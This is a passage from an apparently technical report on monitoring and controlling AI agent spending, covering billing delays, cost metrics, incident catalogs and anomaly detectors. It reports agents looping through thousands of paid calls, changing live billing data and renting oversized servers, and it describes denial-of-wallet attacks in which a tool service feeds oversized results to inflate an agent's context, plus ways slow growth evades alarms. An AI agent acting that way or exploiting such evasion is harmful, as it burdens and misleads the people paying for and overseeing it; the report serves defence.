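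In November 2025 AWS removed one source of delay by having the detector compare rolling 24-hour periods. Previously, it compared the unfinished current day with the full totals of earlier days. Suppose an account normally costs $10 an hour, or $240 a day, and an agent doubles that rate at midnight. By noon the day's cost is $240, which looks normal when compared with full days. The cost over the latest 24 hours is $360, which is 50% more than normal. The detector still has to wait for the cost data to arrive.

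Outside tools can add further delay. Broadcom's *AWS cost data 48 hours behind* explains that the latest full day of costs in CloudHealth, its cost-management product, is from two days earlier. *Anomaly Detection report did not consider a spike on a certain day*, also from Broadcom, describes AWS usage reports for November that kept arriving well into December. A detector that has already checked a day can miss a spike that first appears in the data weeks later.

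Faults in the billing system can also delay cost data. A status page from the cost-monitoring company Anodot (2024) reproduces an AWS statement about cost data that was late for nearly four days, between March 21 and March 25, 2024. During such a fault, a flat line on a cost chart could mean steady spending or missing data, so the chart should show the time of the latest data.

AWS's *AGENTCOST07-BP02 Establish proactive anomaly detection for agent cost patterns* recommends billing data as a backstop for gradual cost increases that operational metrics miss. The team first has to tag cloud resources by agent so that AWS can divide the bill the same way.

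### Spending that the records miss

Models usually send a reply in pieces, with the usage report at the end. If the user cancels or the connection drops, that report may never arrive, as Khan notes, and the provider may still charge for the work. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative AI metrics* forbids software from reporting usage when it can neither obtain nor count the tokens. This leaves a gap in the data, which is better than a false zero. If two calls cost $0.02 and $0.04 and a third call's cost is unknown, the average of the known costs is $0.03, but recording the third as zero would lower the average to $0.02.

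Even when missing usage reports are recorded as missing, the average can be misleading. People sometimes interrupt an agent because it seems stuck, so missing reports probably cluster in the sessions that most need attention. A team can estimate a cancelled call's input by adding the previous call's input, the reply to that call, and any tool results that followed. It should mark the figure as an estimate until it can check the provider's statement.

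Software also undercounts if it estimates output from the visible text, because it misses hidden reasoning. When an agent writes 800 visible tokens after 2,400 tokens of reasoning, the provider charges for 3,200, four times the visible amount. Khan adds that a limit on output length doesn't reliably cap this reasoning. Software that has the full usage report can overcount by adding the reasoning tokens to the standard output count, which already includes them. In this example, it would record 5,600 tokens.

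A price change alters the dollar figures even when the agent's behaviour stays the same. If a price rises by 20% overnight, every session looks 20% more expensive the next day, and a detector that uses only dollars may flag them all. If each record includes a price version, the team can recalculate old sessions at the new price before comparing them with new ones. It is also safer for the price table to return an error for a model it doesn't list than to return zero, which would make an agent that switches to that model appear to cost nothing.

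Rented servers can keep incurring charges after the agent that started them has stopped. The agent's session record may close at $2 while the servers still cost $50 an hour. If an agent creates a server without a tag, the bill won't show which agent incurred the charge. A team can configure the cloud account to reject untagged servers, and it can keep a task's cost record open until every resource the task created has shut down.

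Monitoring costs money too. If a second model rereads the agent's whole history after each call, it processes roughly as many input tokens as the agent does, another 10.9 million in the 100-call example. The monitor should have its own agent ID, with the monitored agent recorded as its parent. Its cost then counts towards the task, and the team can still see how much of the total was spent on monitoring.

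### Cost per completed task

An agent with a low cost per call can still be expensive per successful task. Suppose one bug-fixing agent costs 1 cent per call, makes 60 calls per attempt and succeeds half the time, while another costs 3 cents per call, makes 15 calls per attempt and succeeds 90% of the time. The first agent costs $1.20 per successful fix on average, compared with $0.50 for the second.

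| | First agent | Second agent |
|---|---|---|
| Cost per call | $0.01 | $0.03 |
| Cost per attempt | $0.60 | $0.45 |
| Cost per completed task | $1.20 | $0.50 |

The last row divides the money spent on all attempts, including failures, by the number of tasks completed. By that measure, the first agent costs 2.4 times as much as the second, although each of its calls costs a third as much. Cost per completed task is one of the metrics AWS recommends monitoring. It can also show savings that don't appear in token counts, such as those from compaction in *Bud ContextCompact 2.0*.

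To calculate cost per successful task, a team needs a task ID that covers every attempt and an outcome field that it can update later. An agent may report success on Monday, and an engineer may reject its pull request on Thursday. If the team never corrects Monday's record, the agent looks cheaper than it is. The measure is also unstable when few tasks succeed, and undefined when none do.

Liu and Li propose a finer test of waste. An event's contribution is

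ΔU(e) = U(run) − U(run without e)

where U measures how well the run achieved its goal. An expensive event with no contribution is a candidate for removal. To measure this directly, researchers have to rerun the agent from that point with the event taken out, which costs money. Since ordinary reruns of a bug fix can differ twofold in cost, one such comparison proves little about savings. For routine monitoring, the outcome of the whole task is a more practical measure.

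The calculation should also include people's time. If an engineer who costs $90 an hour spends ten minutes reviewing each fix, the review costs $15, or thirty times what the second agent spent on a completed task. An agent that used twice as many tokens but halved the review time would save $7 per fix.

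## Why agents overspend: recorded incidents and deliberate attacks

A high cost per completed task shows that an agent is wasting money, but not how. The most detailed evidence on causes comes from Khan, who searched the public issue trackers of open-source agent software, where users report faults and developers reply. The catalog has 110 entries from 2023 to April 2026. In 63 of them, which Khan calls confirmed incidents, a user reported an actual overrun. The other 47 are supporting entries: 28 in which developers acknowledged that a spending limit was missing or broken, 14 requests for such a limit and 5 borderline cases.

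Most of the reported sums are small. The largest, about $2,150 that one user spent unintentionally, makes up most of the catalog's dollar total.

### Eight mechanisms

Khan sorts the entries by what drove up the cost. The last column counts frameworks, which are software toolkits for building agents.

| Mechanism | What goes wrong | Entries | Frameworks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retry loops | The agent repeats a failing step | 27 | 12 |
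| Hidden costs | The software reports usage wrongly or not at all | 22 | 9 |
| Growing context | Calls carry more and more text | 13 | 7 |
| Storage | Saved data adds to the cost | 13 | 5 |
| Missing budgets | The software has no working spending limit | 12 | 6 |
| Delegation | Several agents spend at once | 11 | 6 |
| Ignored settings | The software drops an option that the user set | 6 | 3 |
| Images | The software sends images in an expensive form | 6 | 2 |

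In a retry loop, a step fails, the model tries it again, and nothing limits the number of attempts. Khan reproduced one such loop from the LangGraph framework, in which eight calls cost about half a cent. At that rate, a loop that makes a call every ten seconds would cost $6 a day, and its owner might never notice. At five cents a call, the same loop would cost $432 a day.

Two of the catalog's entries describe Claude Code looping in compaction, the step that shortens a long history. This can happen when the shortened history still fills the context, so the agent immediately compacts it again. In one report, the user spent $235 in four days, or about $59 a day, while Anthropic gives an average of $13 for a developer's active day. Anthropic fixed that fault within two days. The other report links to at least ten more with the same pattern, filed between August and December 2025.

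Hidden costs let an overrun continue, though they don't start it. Khan cites four issues in the Pydantic AI framework where usage data was missing or wrong. Hidden reasoning makes this worse, because a model can produce 5 to 50 times as many reasoning tokens as visible ones.

The context can grow in several parts of the software. In DSPy, which improves prompts automatically, the optimizer included training data in its prompts and overshot by 70%. In the smolagents framework, the agent's own steps accumulate. Its developers decided against shortening them "because that would introduce silent errors". That concern is reasonable, since an agent that loses part of a tool result may give a wrong answer without warning, but keeping every step in full means the user pays for the whole history.

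The largest single call in the catalog came from an observer, a second model that processes a record of what an agent has done, so a chart of the main agent's tokens would not include it. This observer, in the Mastra framework, read up to 2 million tokens in one call during runs with many tool results. At $3 per million input tokens, a call of that size costs $6, about 60 times as much as the entire five-call bug fix.

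Stored data can raise costs when an agent searches it and adds the results to its context. If an agent saves the same 5,000-token document on each of ten runs, a later search may return all ten copies, and the model then reads 50,000 tokens instead of 5,000 for the same information.

Missing budgets include limits that exist but don't work. Some frameworks have no limit on total spending, and others require developers to write extra code to set one. Khan also found limits that stopped working after an update and limits that didn't count prompt tokens. Leaving out prompt tokens is a serious fault for agents because most of the tokens they use are input. Even a working limit can cause trouble. A multi-agent example in Pydantic AI's documentation fails because it hits the framework's default token limit. When a user asked how OpenAI's Agents SDK could finish gracefully after reaching its turn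 limit, a developer replied, "We don't have anything amazing here right now."

A spending limit that works for a single agent can fail when the agent delegates to sub-agents. Suppose three sub-agents share a budget with $10 left, and each is about to make a $4 call. If all three check the balance before any of them records its spending, each finds enough money and proceeds, and together they spend $12. This fault appears only when the sub-agents run at the same time, so a developer who tests them one by one won't find it.

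Users have a harder time suspecting a setting that the software ignores, because they believe they have already dealt with the cost. In one of the Pydantic AI issues, the software silently dropped the setting that turns reasoning off, so the model could keep reasoning at the user's expense.

The clearest image case comes from LangChain, a framework related to LangGraph. LangChain inserted an image into the prompt as a long string of characters, so the model had to read it as text. The image took up 254,201 tokens, 31 times as many as the model could accept, and the request failed. A model with a larger context window might have accepted it. At $3 per million tokens, the image would then have cost 76 cents, and every later call that included it would have added to the cost.

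### How well the categories hold up

A second person labelled the entries independently, and Khan measured how often the two agreed with Cohen's kappa, a statistic that corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. The first comparison used four labels for the type of case: a fixed bug, an unfixed bug, a feature request, or a developer's statement about the wider problem. The raters agreed on 101 of 113 ratings, or 89.4%. Given how often they used each label, they would have agreed on about 35% by chance, so kappa was (0.894 − 0.35) / (1 − 0.35), or 0.837, which is high agreement.

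However, it does not directly support the figure of 63 confirmed incidents. Khan labelled 82 of the 110 entries as bugs, then used a separate editorial grouping to decide which entries were confirmed incidents. The raters also had the most trouble telling unfixed bugs from feature requests. A user who asks "Can we control X?" may be describing a fault or asking for something new.

For the eight mechanisms, kappa was only 0.44. If both raters used the mechanisms about as often as the table shows, they chose the same one for roughly 53% of entries. They agreed most on hidden costs (0.78) and images (0.65). Many incidents under the other mechanisms fit two descriptions. In one case, which was both a retry loop and an ignored setting, a user wanted to turn off retries after a timeout, but the software ignored the maximum-retries setting.

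The difference between 27 retry loops and 22 hidden costs therefore means little. The list is still useful for checking a new agent, and the overlap is a reason to keep looking after finding one cause. In the timeout case, stopping the loop without fixing the setting would have left the next user with the same problem.

### Why the catalog gives no failure rate

Khan's 63 incidents do not give a failure rate, because that would require a count of all runs, and issue trackers contain mostly complaints. The incidents could have come from a hundred thousand runs or a hundred billion. Khan also selected projects partly because they had a budget option or a report of overspending, and then searched them for words such as "runaway" and "infinite loop". The sample excludes closed products and incidents that companies recorded only in private.

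The number of entries per year rose from 18 in 2023 to 52 in 2025, but the use of agents also grew. Agents may be failing more often, or more people may simply be using them and reporting problems.

To check whether the selection had created the pattern, Khan examined a second group of 20 agent projects, chosen by popularity on GitHub. Khan read 186 of their 3,461 issues in detail and found 63 that qualified (matching the first figure by coincidence), spread across 12 projects. Only one person labelled the issues, often from little more than a title and a first comment. Still, the result makes it unlikely that overruns are limited to a few badly built frameworks.

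Khan also reports finding no overrun that anyone prevented before a user had paid. This is weak evidence that limits fail, because people report overruns after they happen and have nothing to report when a limit stops an agent in time.

Other incident counts have similar problems. *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, by the data-security company Cyera, lists 137 incidents in which agents did real-world damage. The text counts 19 of them as financial harm, a category that includes runaway bills and trading losses, but the chart shows 10. By either figure, reports of deleted data and code are several times as common as reports of financial harm. Deletions may happen more often, or people may just notice a deleted database sooner than a large bill.

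### Three bills from outside the catalog

The largest of three widely reported bills came from an accounting agent. *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill* (Pogorelec, 2026), an article on a report by Google and its security firm Mandiant, covers the case, and *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill* (Churchill, 2026) gives the details. A global financial company had set the agent to resolve anomalies in its ledger, with permission to read and change internal billing databases. When the agent came across a corrupted empty value, its formatting tool failed, and it tried one correction after another. In under an hour it made more than 15,000 paid calls, ran up about $50,000 in cloud charges and disrupted live transactions.

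Those figures work out to about $3.33 per call and more than four calls a second. At Claude Fable 5.2's full input price, $3.33 would pay for over 400,000 tokens. A single agent that waits for each reply could not make four such calls every second. Either many calls ran in parallel, or some went to paid services other than a language model. In the second case, token records would have covered only part of the cost.

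Nobody attacked the agent, and Churchill argues that no amount of adversarial testing would have caught the problem. But an ordinary fault test might have, such as giving the agent a record that breaks its formatting tool and checking whether the agent stops. Churchill is more convincing on permissions. If the agent had only been able to propose corrections for a person to apply, the loop would still have wasted money but would not have changed live data.

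The second bill, for $6,531, came from the agent that rented oversized AWS servers to scan a hobbyist network. Renting servers takes only a few tool calls, so the agent could overspend without a fault or a loop.

Kelly, writing for Waxell, concludes that controls should check the tool call itself, because a limit on model calls doesn't cover servers, and cloud charges appear late. Waxell sells controls for agents, so it has a commercial interest in this conclusion, but the conclusion fits the facts of the case.

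The third bill was much smaller. *This CEO caught his AI agent wasting $1,000 in tokens* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes how Branden Jenkins, who runs the software company Maxio, wrote code with Claude over a weekend, partly from a phone. During dinner, he checked a usage dashboard and found that the sessions had cost $1,000.

Jenkins paid for the tokens from a prepaid wallet, which Jenkins had set to add another $1,000 from a card each time it was empty. This removed the limit a prepaid balance normally provides, because the agent no longer had to stop when the money ran out. Many Maxio employees have spending limits and need approval to exceed them, but the chief executive had no limit.

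Jenkins blames the overspending on the agent's mistakes, expensive models used for simple work, and long conversations that drifted towards results nobody wanted. The last cause is hard to detect from usage data, because every call may look normal and every step may succeed while a person keeps asking for more. Only that person can tell that the whole direction was wrong and the work was wasted, often not until afterwards.

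Large companies can overspend in the same undramatic way. Lichtenberg mentions reports that Uber used up its 2026 budget for AI coding in four months, and that Amazon spent $500 million on AI in a single month after giving employees access without usage caps. In a survey by WitnessAI, which sells AI security products, 68% of US companies said at least some of their AI projects had gone over budget in the past year. That figure includes overruns caused by bad forecasts and popular tools as well as runaway agents, so it can't be used as the failure rate missing from Khan's catalog.

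### How a denial-of-wallet attack works

All of these overruns were accidental. In a denial-of-wallet attack, somebody deliberately makes the victim pay for useless computation. Researchers first described the attack before AI agents existed, for cloud services that charge by the request, where an attacker can send cheap requests that the victim has to pay for.

Attackers can also raise an agent's bill through its tools, because reading whatever the tools return costs money. Zhang and colleagues studied an attacker who controls the results of one remote service that an agent already uses, such as a document search, but has neither the victim's password nor access to the victim's computers. When the agent calls the service during an ordinary task, the service returns a plausible but oversized result and suggests that there is more to fetch. If the agent keeps that result in its history, the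 model provider charges for it again on every later call to the model.

Checking the service's identity does not prevent this, because the operator approved the service. Checking the result's format doesn't help either, because an oversized result can be correctly formatted.

Zhang and colleagues first tested whether the extra text persists. They gave the same three-page document task to GPT-5.5 in eight sessions and, in some of them, added 400 tokens of padding to the results. When they padded only the first result, each of the next three calls contained about 400 extra tokens. When they padded every result, the excess grew from 404 to 812 to 1,214 tokens. Removing the padding before it entered the history eliminated the excess.

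The agent completed the task correctly in all eight sessions, so the user would have had no reason to complain. But the test was small, and two sessions had unexplained jumps in their token counts, which the researchers left out of the comparison.

An attacker can also raise the cost by prompting the model to write long answers, which cost more per token, or by making the agent run for more calls. The main study, from September 2026, tested six attacks that used these methods in different ways. It covered 243 runs, including some harmless ones for comparison, on six families of models, including GPT-4o, Mistral Large and Llama 3.3.

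### Why a 14,293-fold increase cost so little

To measure the effect, Zhang and colleagues divided the input tokens of a whole session by the input tokens of its first call:

amplification = (input of call 1 + input of call 2 + … + input of call N) / input of call 1

The highest amplification was 14,293, yet the most expensive attack session cost only $3.404 at list prices, compared with $0.025 for the most expensive harmless session. The session with the highest amplification may not be the most expensive one, because the researchers had prices for only some runs.

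The ratio can be very large when its denominator is small. A test agent with a one-line task and one simple tool may have only a few dozen tokens in its first call. The table compares a hypothetical attack that starts from 50 tokens with two healthy runs: the five-call bug fix and the 100-call example. The total for the 100-call example comes from the cumulative-input formula. The costs assume $3 per million input tokens and no caching.

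| Run | First call | Total input | Amplification | Input cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five-call bug fix | 7,895 | 55,075 | 7 | $0.17 |
| Healthy 100-call run | 10,000 | 10.9 million | 1,090 | $32.70 |
| Hypothetical attack | 50 | 714,650 | 14,293 | $2.14 |

The healthy 100-call run costs 15 times as much as the attack, although its amplification is 13 times lower. The amplification ratio measures how much a session has grown from its starting point, which is useful for comparing attacks on the same agent. It doesn't measure how much money the victim lost, and it is a poor way to compare agents whose first calls differ in size.

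The dollar figures cover only the 78 of 256 sessions for which the researchers had prices, and only nine of those 78 were harmless. The harmless sessions had a different task from the attacks, so the task may explain some of the gap between $3.404 and $0.025. The figures are also based on list prices and leave out cache discounts.

The 69 priced attack sessions cost 82 cents on average, and 51 of them cost more than 10 cents. Harmless sessions averaged 1.4 cents. If a company ran 10,000 sessions a day and all of them called the compromised service, its daily bill would rise from $140 to $8,200 at these averages. For a company of that size, the number of affected sessions matters more than the cost of the worst one.

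### Longer sessions cost more

Across 24 combinations of model family and attack, amplification correlated with the average number of turns (rank correlation 0.79). An aggressive attack could therefore do less damage than a gradual one. On Llama 3.3, all nine runs of the most direct attack ended within two turns, with an average amplification of 22.6. An attack that began with small results and enlarged them later reached 385.7.

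When the researchers held the length constant, most of the effect disappeared. In a separate test, where every session ran for four turns and the cost figures included cache discounts, the direct attack cost 25% to 31% more than a harmless session with the same schedule. The attack that began small cost about the same as a harmless session on one provider and 12% less on the other, probably because four turns gave it little time to grow.

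The results therefore depend heavily on how long each agent could run, and the records of the main study don't include the maximum number of turns. An agent that can work for days might lose far more than $3.40 to the same attack, or it might recognise that the service is useless and stop using it. Zhang and colleagues saw large differences between repeated runs of one attack on one model, so a team can't determine from a single test whether its own agent is safe.

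*Understanding and mitigating the risks of OpenClaw for non-technical users* (Zheng, Tan and Lin, 2026) cites a test of a malicious add-on for OpenClaw, a popular agent that runs on the user's own computer. The add-on led the agent into repeated rounds of verification and raised its token use to six or seven times that of a harmless run, or about nine times in the worst configuration. These ratios compare a whole attacked run with a whole normal run, so a victim's token bill would rise by roughly the same factor. They can't be compared with 14,293, which is measured against a single call.

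When a step of the malicious procedure was unreliable, the agent sometimes combined other tools on its own to get around it, which reduced the wasted work.

Few tools have protection of their own. Zhang and colleagues examined 95 randomly chosen projects that connect agents to tools through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard. Only 17 had any safeguard against this kind of growth that was verifiable in the code, and just one limited cost. These counts are weak evidence of how many agents are exposed, because the program that runs the agent is a better place for such a limit. A malicious service would not limit itself, while that program controls what enters the history and can add up the spending across all tools.

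Nobody has established how common denial-of-wallet attacks on agents are. Zhang and colleagues assume that the attacker already controls a service and do not estimate how often that happens or what the attacker would gain. The motive is unclear because the money goes to the model provider, not the attacker, though a competitor or an extortionist might still want to cause the loss.

### Stolen access to models

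Criminals have a clearer motive to steal access to a company's models, because they can use the models for free. Sugue (2026), in *Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills*, describes a November warning by Mandiant and Google's threat researchers, based on incidents they investigated. Attackers used stolen credentials to run models on company accounts, sometimes running up charges of more than $100,000 in a day. Muncaster (2026), in *LLMJacking is Costing Some Businesses Up to $1m*, reports losses of up to $1 million.

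These sums are far larger than those in the denial-of-wallet tests, partly because an attacker with a stolen key doesn't need the victim's agent to keep working. The attacker can send as many requests as the account allows, at any hour, to the most expensive model available.

The two attacks also leave different records. In a denial-of-wallet attack, the victim's own agent makes the calls, so its session records show the extra tokens under a genuine task. A thief's calls go directly to the provider, so they don't appear in the victim's session records. Comparing the session records with the provider's usage data would reveal the theft, but a monthly check is too slow, because theft at $100,000 a day would cost $3 million in a month.

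## Detecting abnormal consumption

Runaway agents and stolen keys can cost so much in a day that a company needs an alarm that works within minutes or hours. To build one, a team has to decide what to measure, what range is normal, how to score a departure from that range, what score triggers an alert, and who responds to it.

### Calls, sessions, agents and hours

A runaway session can stand out among individual sessions but go unnoticed in a total. Suppose a team's agents run 100 sessions an hour at an average of $1 each, with a standard deviation (a measure of the typical distance from the average) of $1.31. One session gets stuck and costs $20, which is more than 14 standard deviations above the average session. But it only raises the hourly total from $100 to $119. The total has a standard deviation of about $13, so this rise of 1.5 standard deviations is within the ordinary range.

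Suppose a bad prompt makes every session 50% more expensive. No single session stands out, but the hourly total rises by $50, or nearly four standard deviations. A team therefore needs one detector for single sessions and another for totals by agent or hour. Single calls are also worth checking, because an oversized file or tool result shows up there first.

Liu and Li argue that efficiency should be judged over the whole run, since resource use compounds from call to call and the benefit appears only at the end. A live alarm has to fire before then, but it can compare what a session has used by its thirtieth call with what earlier sessions had used by theirs. Only earlier sessions that reached thirty calls belong in that comparison. *Continue or Restart?* (2026), a study of failure prediction in coding agents, likewise considers only the runs still going at each checkpoint, from 5,000 to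 60,000 tokens.

### Scoring a departure from normal

The most common score is the z-score, which counts standard deviations from the average:

z = (x − mean) / standard deviation

Here x is the new session's cost, and the mean and standard deviation come from past sessions. A single extreme value can distort both. Suppose nine recorded bug fixes cost 7, 8, 9, 10, 10, 11, 12, 13 and 14 cents, and a tenth cost $5 because the agent got stuck and nobody noticed. The mean is then 59 cents and the standard deviation is $1.55, so an alert set three standard deviations above the mean fires only above $5.24 and would miss another stuck agent that spent $5.

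A score based on medians and logarithms avoids this:

robust score = (ln x − median of ln cost) / (1.4826 × MAD)

MAD is the median absolute deviation, the median distance of the log costs from their median. The factor 1.4826 makes the score comparable with a z-score when the log costs follow a bell curve. For the same ten fixes, a score of 3 corresponds to 24 cents, and the $5 session scores 14. Logarithms also let the score compare costs by ratio, which suits agent costs because their spread grows roughly in proportion to their average.

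### Why three standard deviations misfires

AWS advises teams to collect two to four weeks of data, then send a warning at two standard deviations and a critical alert at three. In a normal distribution, 2.3% of values lie more than two standard deviations above the mean and 0.135% lie more than three above it. But session costs are usually skewed, with many cheap sessions and a few very expensive ones.

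A log-normal distribution, in which the logarithm of cost follows a bell curve, is a better approximation. Take a median of $1 and a standard deviation of 1 on the log scale, so that about two thirds of sessions cost between 37 cents and $2.72. Then

mean = e^0.5 = $1.65

standard deviation = √((e − 1) × e) = $2.16

threshold = 1.65 + 3 × 2.16 = $8.13

The natural logarithm of 8.13 is 2.10, and about 1.8% of a bell curve lies more than 2.10 standard deviations above its centre. So about 1.8% of healthy sessions exceed the critical threshold, 13 times the expected share. At 10,000 sessions a day, that means about 180 critical alerts instead of 14.

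AWS also suggests simple multiples as starting points, such as five times the session average for reasoning loops and twice the historical average for workflows with several agents. The table shows how many healthy sessions would exceed each threshold. The middle column uses the spread Smékal measured between reruns of one task, 0.29 on the log scale.

| Alert threshold | Reruns of one task (log spread 0.29) | Mixed sessions (log spread 1) |
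|---|---|---|
| Mean plus 2 standard deviations | 4.0% | 3.7% |
| Mean plus 3 standard deviations | 1.0% | 1.8% |
| Twice the average | 0.6% | 11.6% |
| Five times the average | Almost none | 1.7% |
| 3 standard deviations of logged cost | 0.135% | 0.135% |

The last row has the right false-alarm rate in both columns, but its threshold is 2.4 times the median among reruns of one task and 20 times the median among mixed sessions. With the higher threshold, an agent whose sessions normally cost 10 cents could spend $2 before anyone was alerted. Sorting sessions into comparable groups therefore helps more than refining the formula.

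Two to four weeks of history may also be too little. A team with 20 sessions a day has 280 after two weeks. If costs are log-normal and their natural logarithms have a standard deviation of 1, the standard deviation of the raw costs calculated from 280 sessions will typically be wrong by roughly 30%. Four weeks would reduce the error to around 20%. The standard deviation of the logarithms is wrong by only about 4% after two weeks, which is another reason to use them.

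A team can also set a threshold without assuming that usage follows a particular distribution. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, score runs already known to be good and place the threshold so that a chosen share of them, such as 10%, would trigger an alert. This method is simple, but in 280 sessions only about three lie above a 1% threshold and fewer than one would lie above a 0.135% threshold, so small teams can't verify a rate that low in a month.

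AWS recommends its monitoring service, CloudWatch, for detecting abnormal consumption. CloudWatch trains its model on up to two weeks of data, according to AWS's *Using CloudWatch anomaly detection*. Data from a third and fourth week can't improve the model, but it can be used to count how many alerts the chosen threshold would have raised.

AWS's thresholds work better for an hourly average over many sessions than for the cost of a single session, because averages are less skewed. CloudWatch can also wait until several measurements are abnormal before it sends an alert. If 1.8% of healthy measurements exceed a threshold independently, requiring two out of three cuts false alarms to about 0.1%. Waiting delays the alert, and the real improvement will be smaller because busy periods often last for several measurements.

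Each threshold needs a planned response. AWS recommends written instructions for every type of anomaly, with likely causes and immediate steps. The alert should go to an agent's developers if the extra cost comes from that agent, and to the operations team if the cost is unrelated to any agent's behaviour.

### Catching spikes and slow drift

A z-score treats each value separately, so it catches sudden spikes but is slow to detect a small, lasting rise. An exponentially weighted moving average keeps some memory of earlier values:

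E(today) = λ × x(today) + (1 − λ) × E(yesterday)

In an exponentially weighted moving average, a λ of 0.2 gives today's value a weight of 20%. Once the average has settled, its standard deviation is √(λ / (2 − λ)) times that of the daily values, which is one third here. An alert set at three standard deviations of the average therefore fires when the average moves one standard deviation of the daily values away from normal.

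A cumulative-sum detector, or CUSUM, adds up small excesses:

S(today) = max(0, S(yesterday) + z(today) − k)

The allowance k, often 0.5, filters out ordinary variation, and the alert fires when the sum S exceeds a limit h, often 5. A run of days with slightly high consumption gradually raises S, while ordinary days lower it.

The table compares the three on daily totals that follow a bell curve. The last two rows leave out day-to-day noise.

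| Detector | One-day spike of 4 standard deviations | Lasting rise of 1.5 standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| z-score, alert above 3 | Same day | After 15 days on average |
| Moving average, λ = 0.2 | No alert | Day 5 |
| CUSUM, k = 0.5, h = 5 | No alert | Day 6 |

Running a z-score alongside either of the others covers both patterns at almost no cost.

To detect gradual growth in consumption, a detector needs a fixed reference. Suppose an agent's costs rise by 1% a day and the detector compares each day with the average of the previous fourteen. Each day's costs are only about 8% above that average, which is easy to dismiss, yet after ten weeks they have doubled. A patient attacker could avoid detection by increasing consumption just as gradually. Comparing each month with an approved reference month is crude, but it would catch the doubling.

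### When normal changes

Agent use follows working hours. If a company's agents make 20,000 model calls an hour in the morning and 500 at 3 a.m., then 4,000 calls at 3 a.m. is low for the day but eight times normal for that hour. AWS says CloudWatch learns hourly, daily and weekly patterns. AWS's billing detector also compares costs with similar times on previous days, to avoid false alarms from workloads that differ between morning and evening. But two weeks of data contain only two Monday mornings and perhaps no month-end, so a detector can flag routine month-end accounting as a runaway agent.

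Switching to a new model can change token use in every session at once. If the new model uses 40% more tokens for the same work, a detector with the old baseline will send alerts all day. If it uses 40% fewer, a stuck agent can use more extra tokens before triggering an alert. CloudWatch retrains itself after sudden changes, but until then it can't distinguish an intended change from a fault. A team that switches models should therefore record the date and start a new baseline, beginning with its reruns of familiar tasks.

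Naagarajan and Streif tested a milder change by making an agent choose its words more randomly. They measured their detector by AUROC, the chance that a failed run gets a higher score than a successful one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. With the old baseline, AUROC fell from 0.818 to 0.793, and a new baseline raised it to 0.814. The initial drop was small, but a change of model could be much more disruptive.

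Spending on a newly adopted service has no baseline. AWS's billing detector needs ten days of usage before it can find anomalies in such a service, so an agent that starts renting a type of service the company has never used could run up charges for more than a week before the detector could flag them.

Faults in the history raise the threshold, as the $5 session did. AWS's *Create a CloudWatch alarm based on anomaly detection* calls it critical to exclude outages, deployments and holidays from the training data. However, most flagged sessions are healthy, and excluding them narrows the baseline, which causes more false alerts and more exclusions. It is safer to exclude only sessions that somebody has investigated and found faulty.

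Some anomaly scores tolerate failed runs in the baseline better than others. When 30% of the supposedly good runs had actually failed, the AUROC of Naagarajan and Streif's detector based on the text of the run fell from 0.857 to 0.753. A detector based on the model's internal activations, the numbers a model computes as it reads, did not get worse. Most steps in the failed runs were normal, so including those runs barely changed the average activation.

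### An alarm on growing context

In their study of denial-of-wallet attacks, Zhang and colleagues tested an alarm that needs no history from other sessions. It compares the input size of each call with that of the previous call. If p₁ is the input of the first call and Δp is the increase since the last one, the alarm fires when

Δp > A, or when both Δp / p₁ > R and Δp > F

The moderate preset sets the absolute limit A to 10,000 tokens, the ratio R to 3 and the floor F to 2,000 tokens. The floor prevents alerts when a tiny first call is followed by a small tool result.

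With these values, the size of the first call determines which limit applies. If the first call is below 667 tokens, the alarm fires at any increase above 2,000 tokens. Between 667 and 3,333 tokens, it fires when the increase exceeds three times the first call. Above that, the absolute limit of 10,000 tokens is reached first. The bug-fixing agent's first call was 7,895 tokens, so a tool result of 9,000 tokens would not trigger the alarm.

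The alarm worked well on the recorded attacks. In one configuration, it was the first of four safeguards to fire in 40 of 41 attacks. When the researchers removed it, the other safeguards stopped four of the six attack types at the fourth to sixth turn instead of the second.

The alarm went off in only two of 1,050 harmless sessions, both with very small first calls. However, those sessions lasted at most eight turns and used simulated tool results. Real coding agents often read 12,000-token logs for good reasons, and doing so would set off the alarm.

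Zhang and colleagues also tried a simple limit of 20,000 input tokens. It stopped all six attack types with no false alarms, but on average it acted at turn 4.67, after 26.1% of the attack had got through. A version of the growth alarm adjusted for small first calls acted at turn 2.33, after 5.1%. The limit's lack of false alarms also depends on the sessions being short. The healthy 100-call run, which starts at 10,000 tokens and adds 2,000 per call, would exceed the limit on its seventh call.

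Steady additions of 1,900 tokens never trigger the growth alarm, because 1,900 is below both the floor and the absolute limit. The strict preset has the same floor, so it misses them too. Over 100 calls that start at 10,000 tokens, the agent would use

100 × 10,000 + 4,950 × 1,900 = 10.4 million input tokens

Lowering the floor would not solve the problem, because the healthy run grows slightly faster than this. A detector can't distinguish useful work from waste by growth alone. Zhang and colleagues leave slow attacks to fixed limits on tokens, calls and money, but a detector can also check whether the agent is making progress.

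### Repeated calls, repeated errors and unchanged state

The simplest sign of a stuck agent is that it repeats the same tool call with the same arguments. Alerting on repetition alone causes many false alarms, because a healthy coding agent runs the same test command after every edit, and an agent waiting for a build may check its status twenty times. Repetition is more suspicious when nothing has changed since the last identical call.

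Exact matching can also miss a loop. The stuck agent described at the start tries a series of nearly identical edits, so no two edit calls match exactly. But the same test keeps failing with the same error, and the file returns to the same contents each time the agent undoes an edit. A monitor can detect this repetition by storing a fingerprint of the project's files and the list of failing tests after each step. It should strip timestamps and temporary file names from error messages before comparing them, or identical errors will look different.

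Early in a task, a lack of changes is weak evidence of a problem. In the main dataset of *Continue or Restart?*, which has 67,074 runs, only 32.8% of the runs still active at 20,000 tokens had made a detectable edit, although 87.5% had run a test. A rule that required an edit by then would flag about two thirds of these runs. As with cost, the team has to learn from good runs how long an agent normally goes without changing anything.

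The agent's own account of its progress is weak evidence, especially if an attacker is feeding it false errors to keep it retrying. In *Bounded Autonomy* (2026), Chen, Lyu and colleagues propose that the system around the agent check progress instead. The system divides a task into subtasks and allows the next one only after confirming in the real application, for instance from the order record in a shop's database, that the current one is complete. This is much harder to fool, but it works only if a program can recognise completion, and a database query can't show whether a market analysis is finished.

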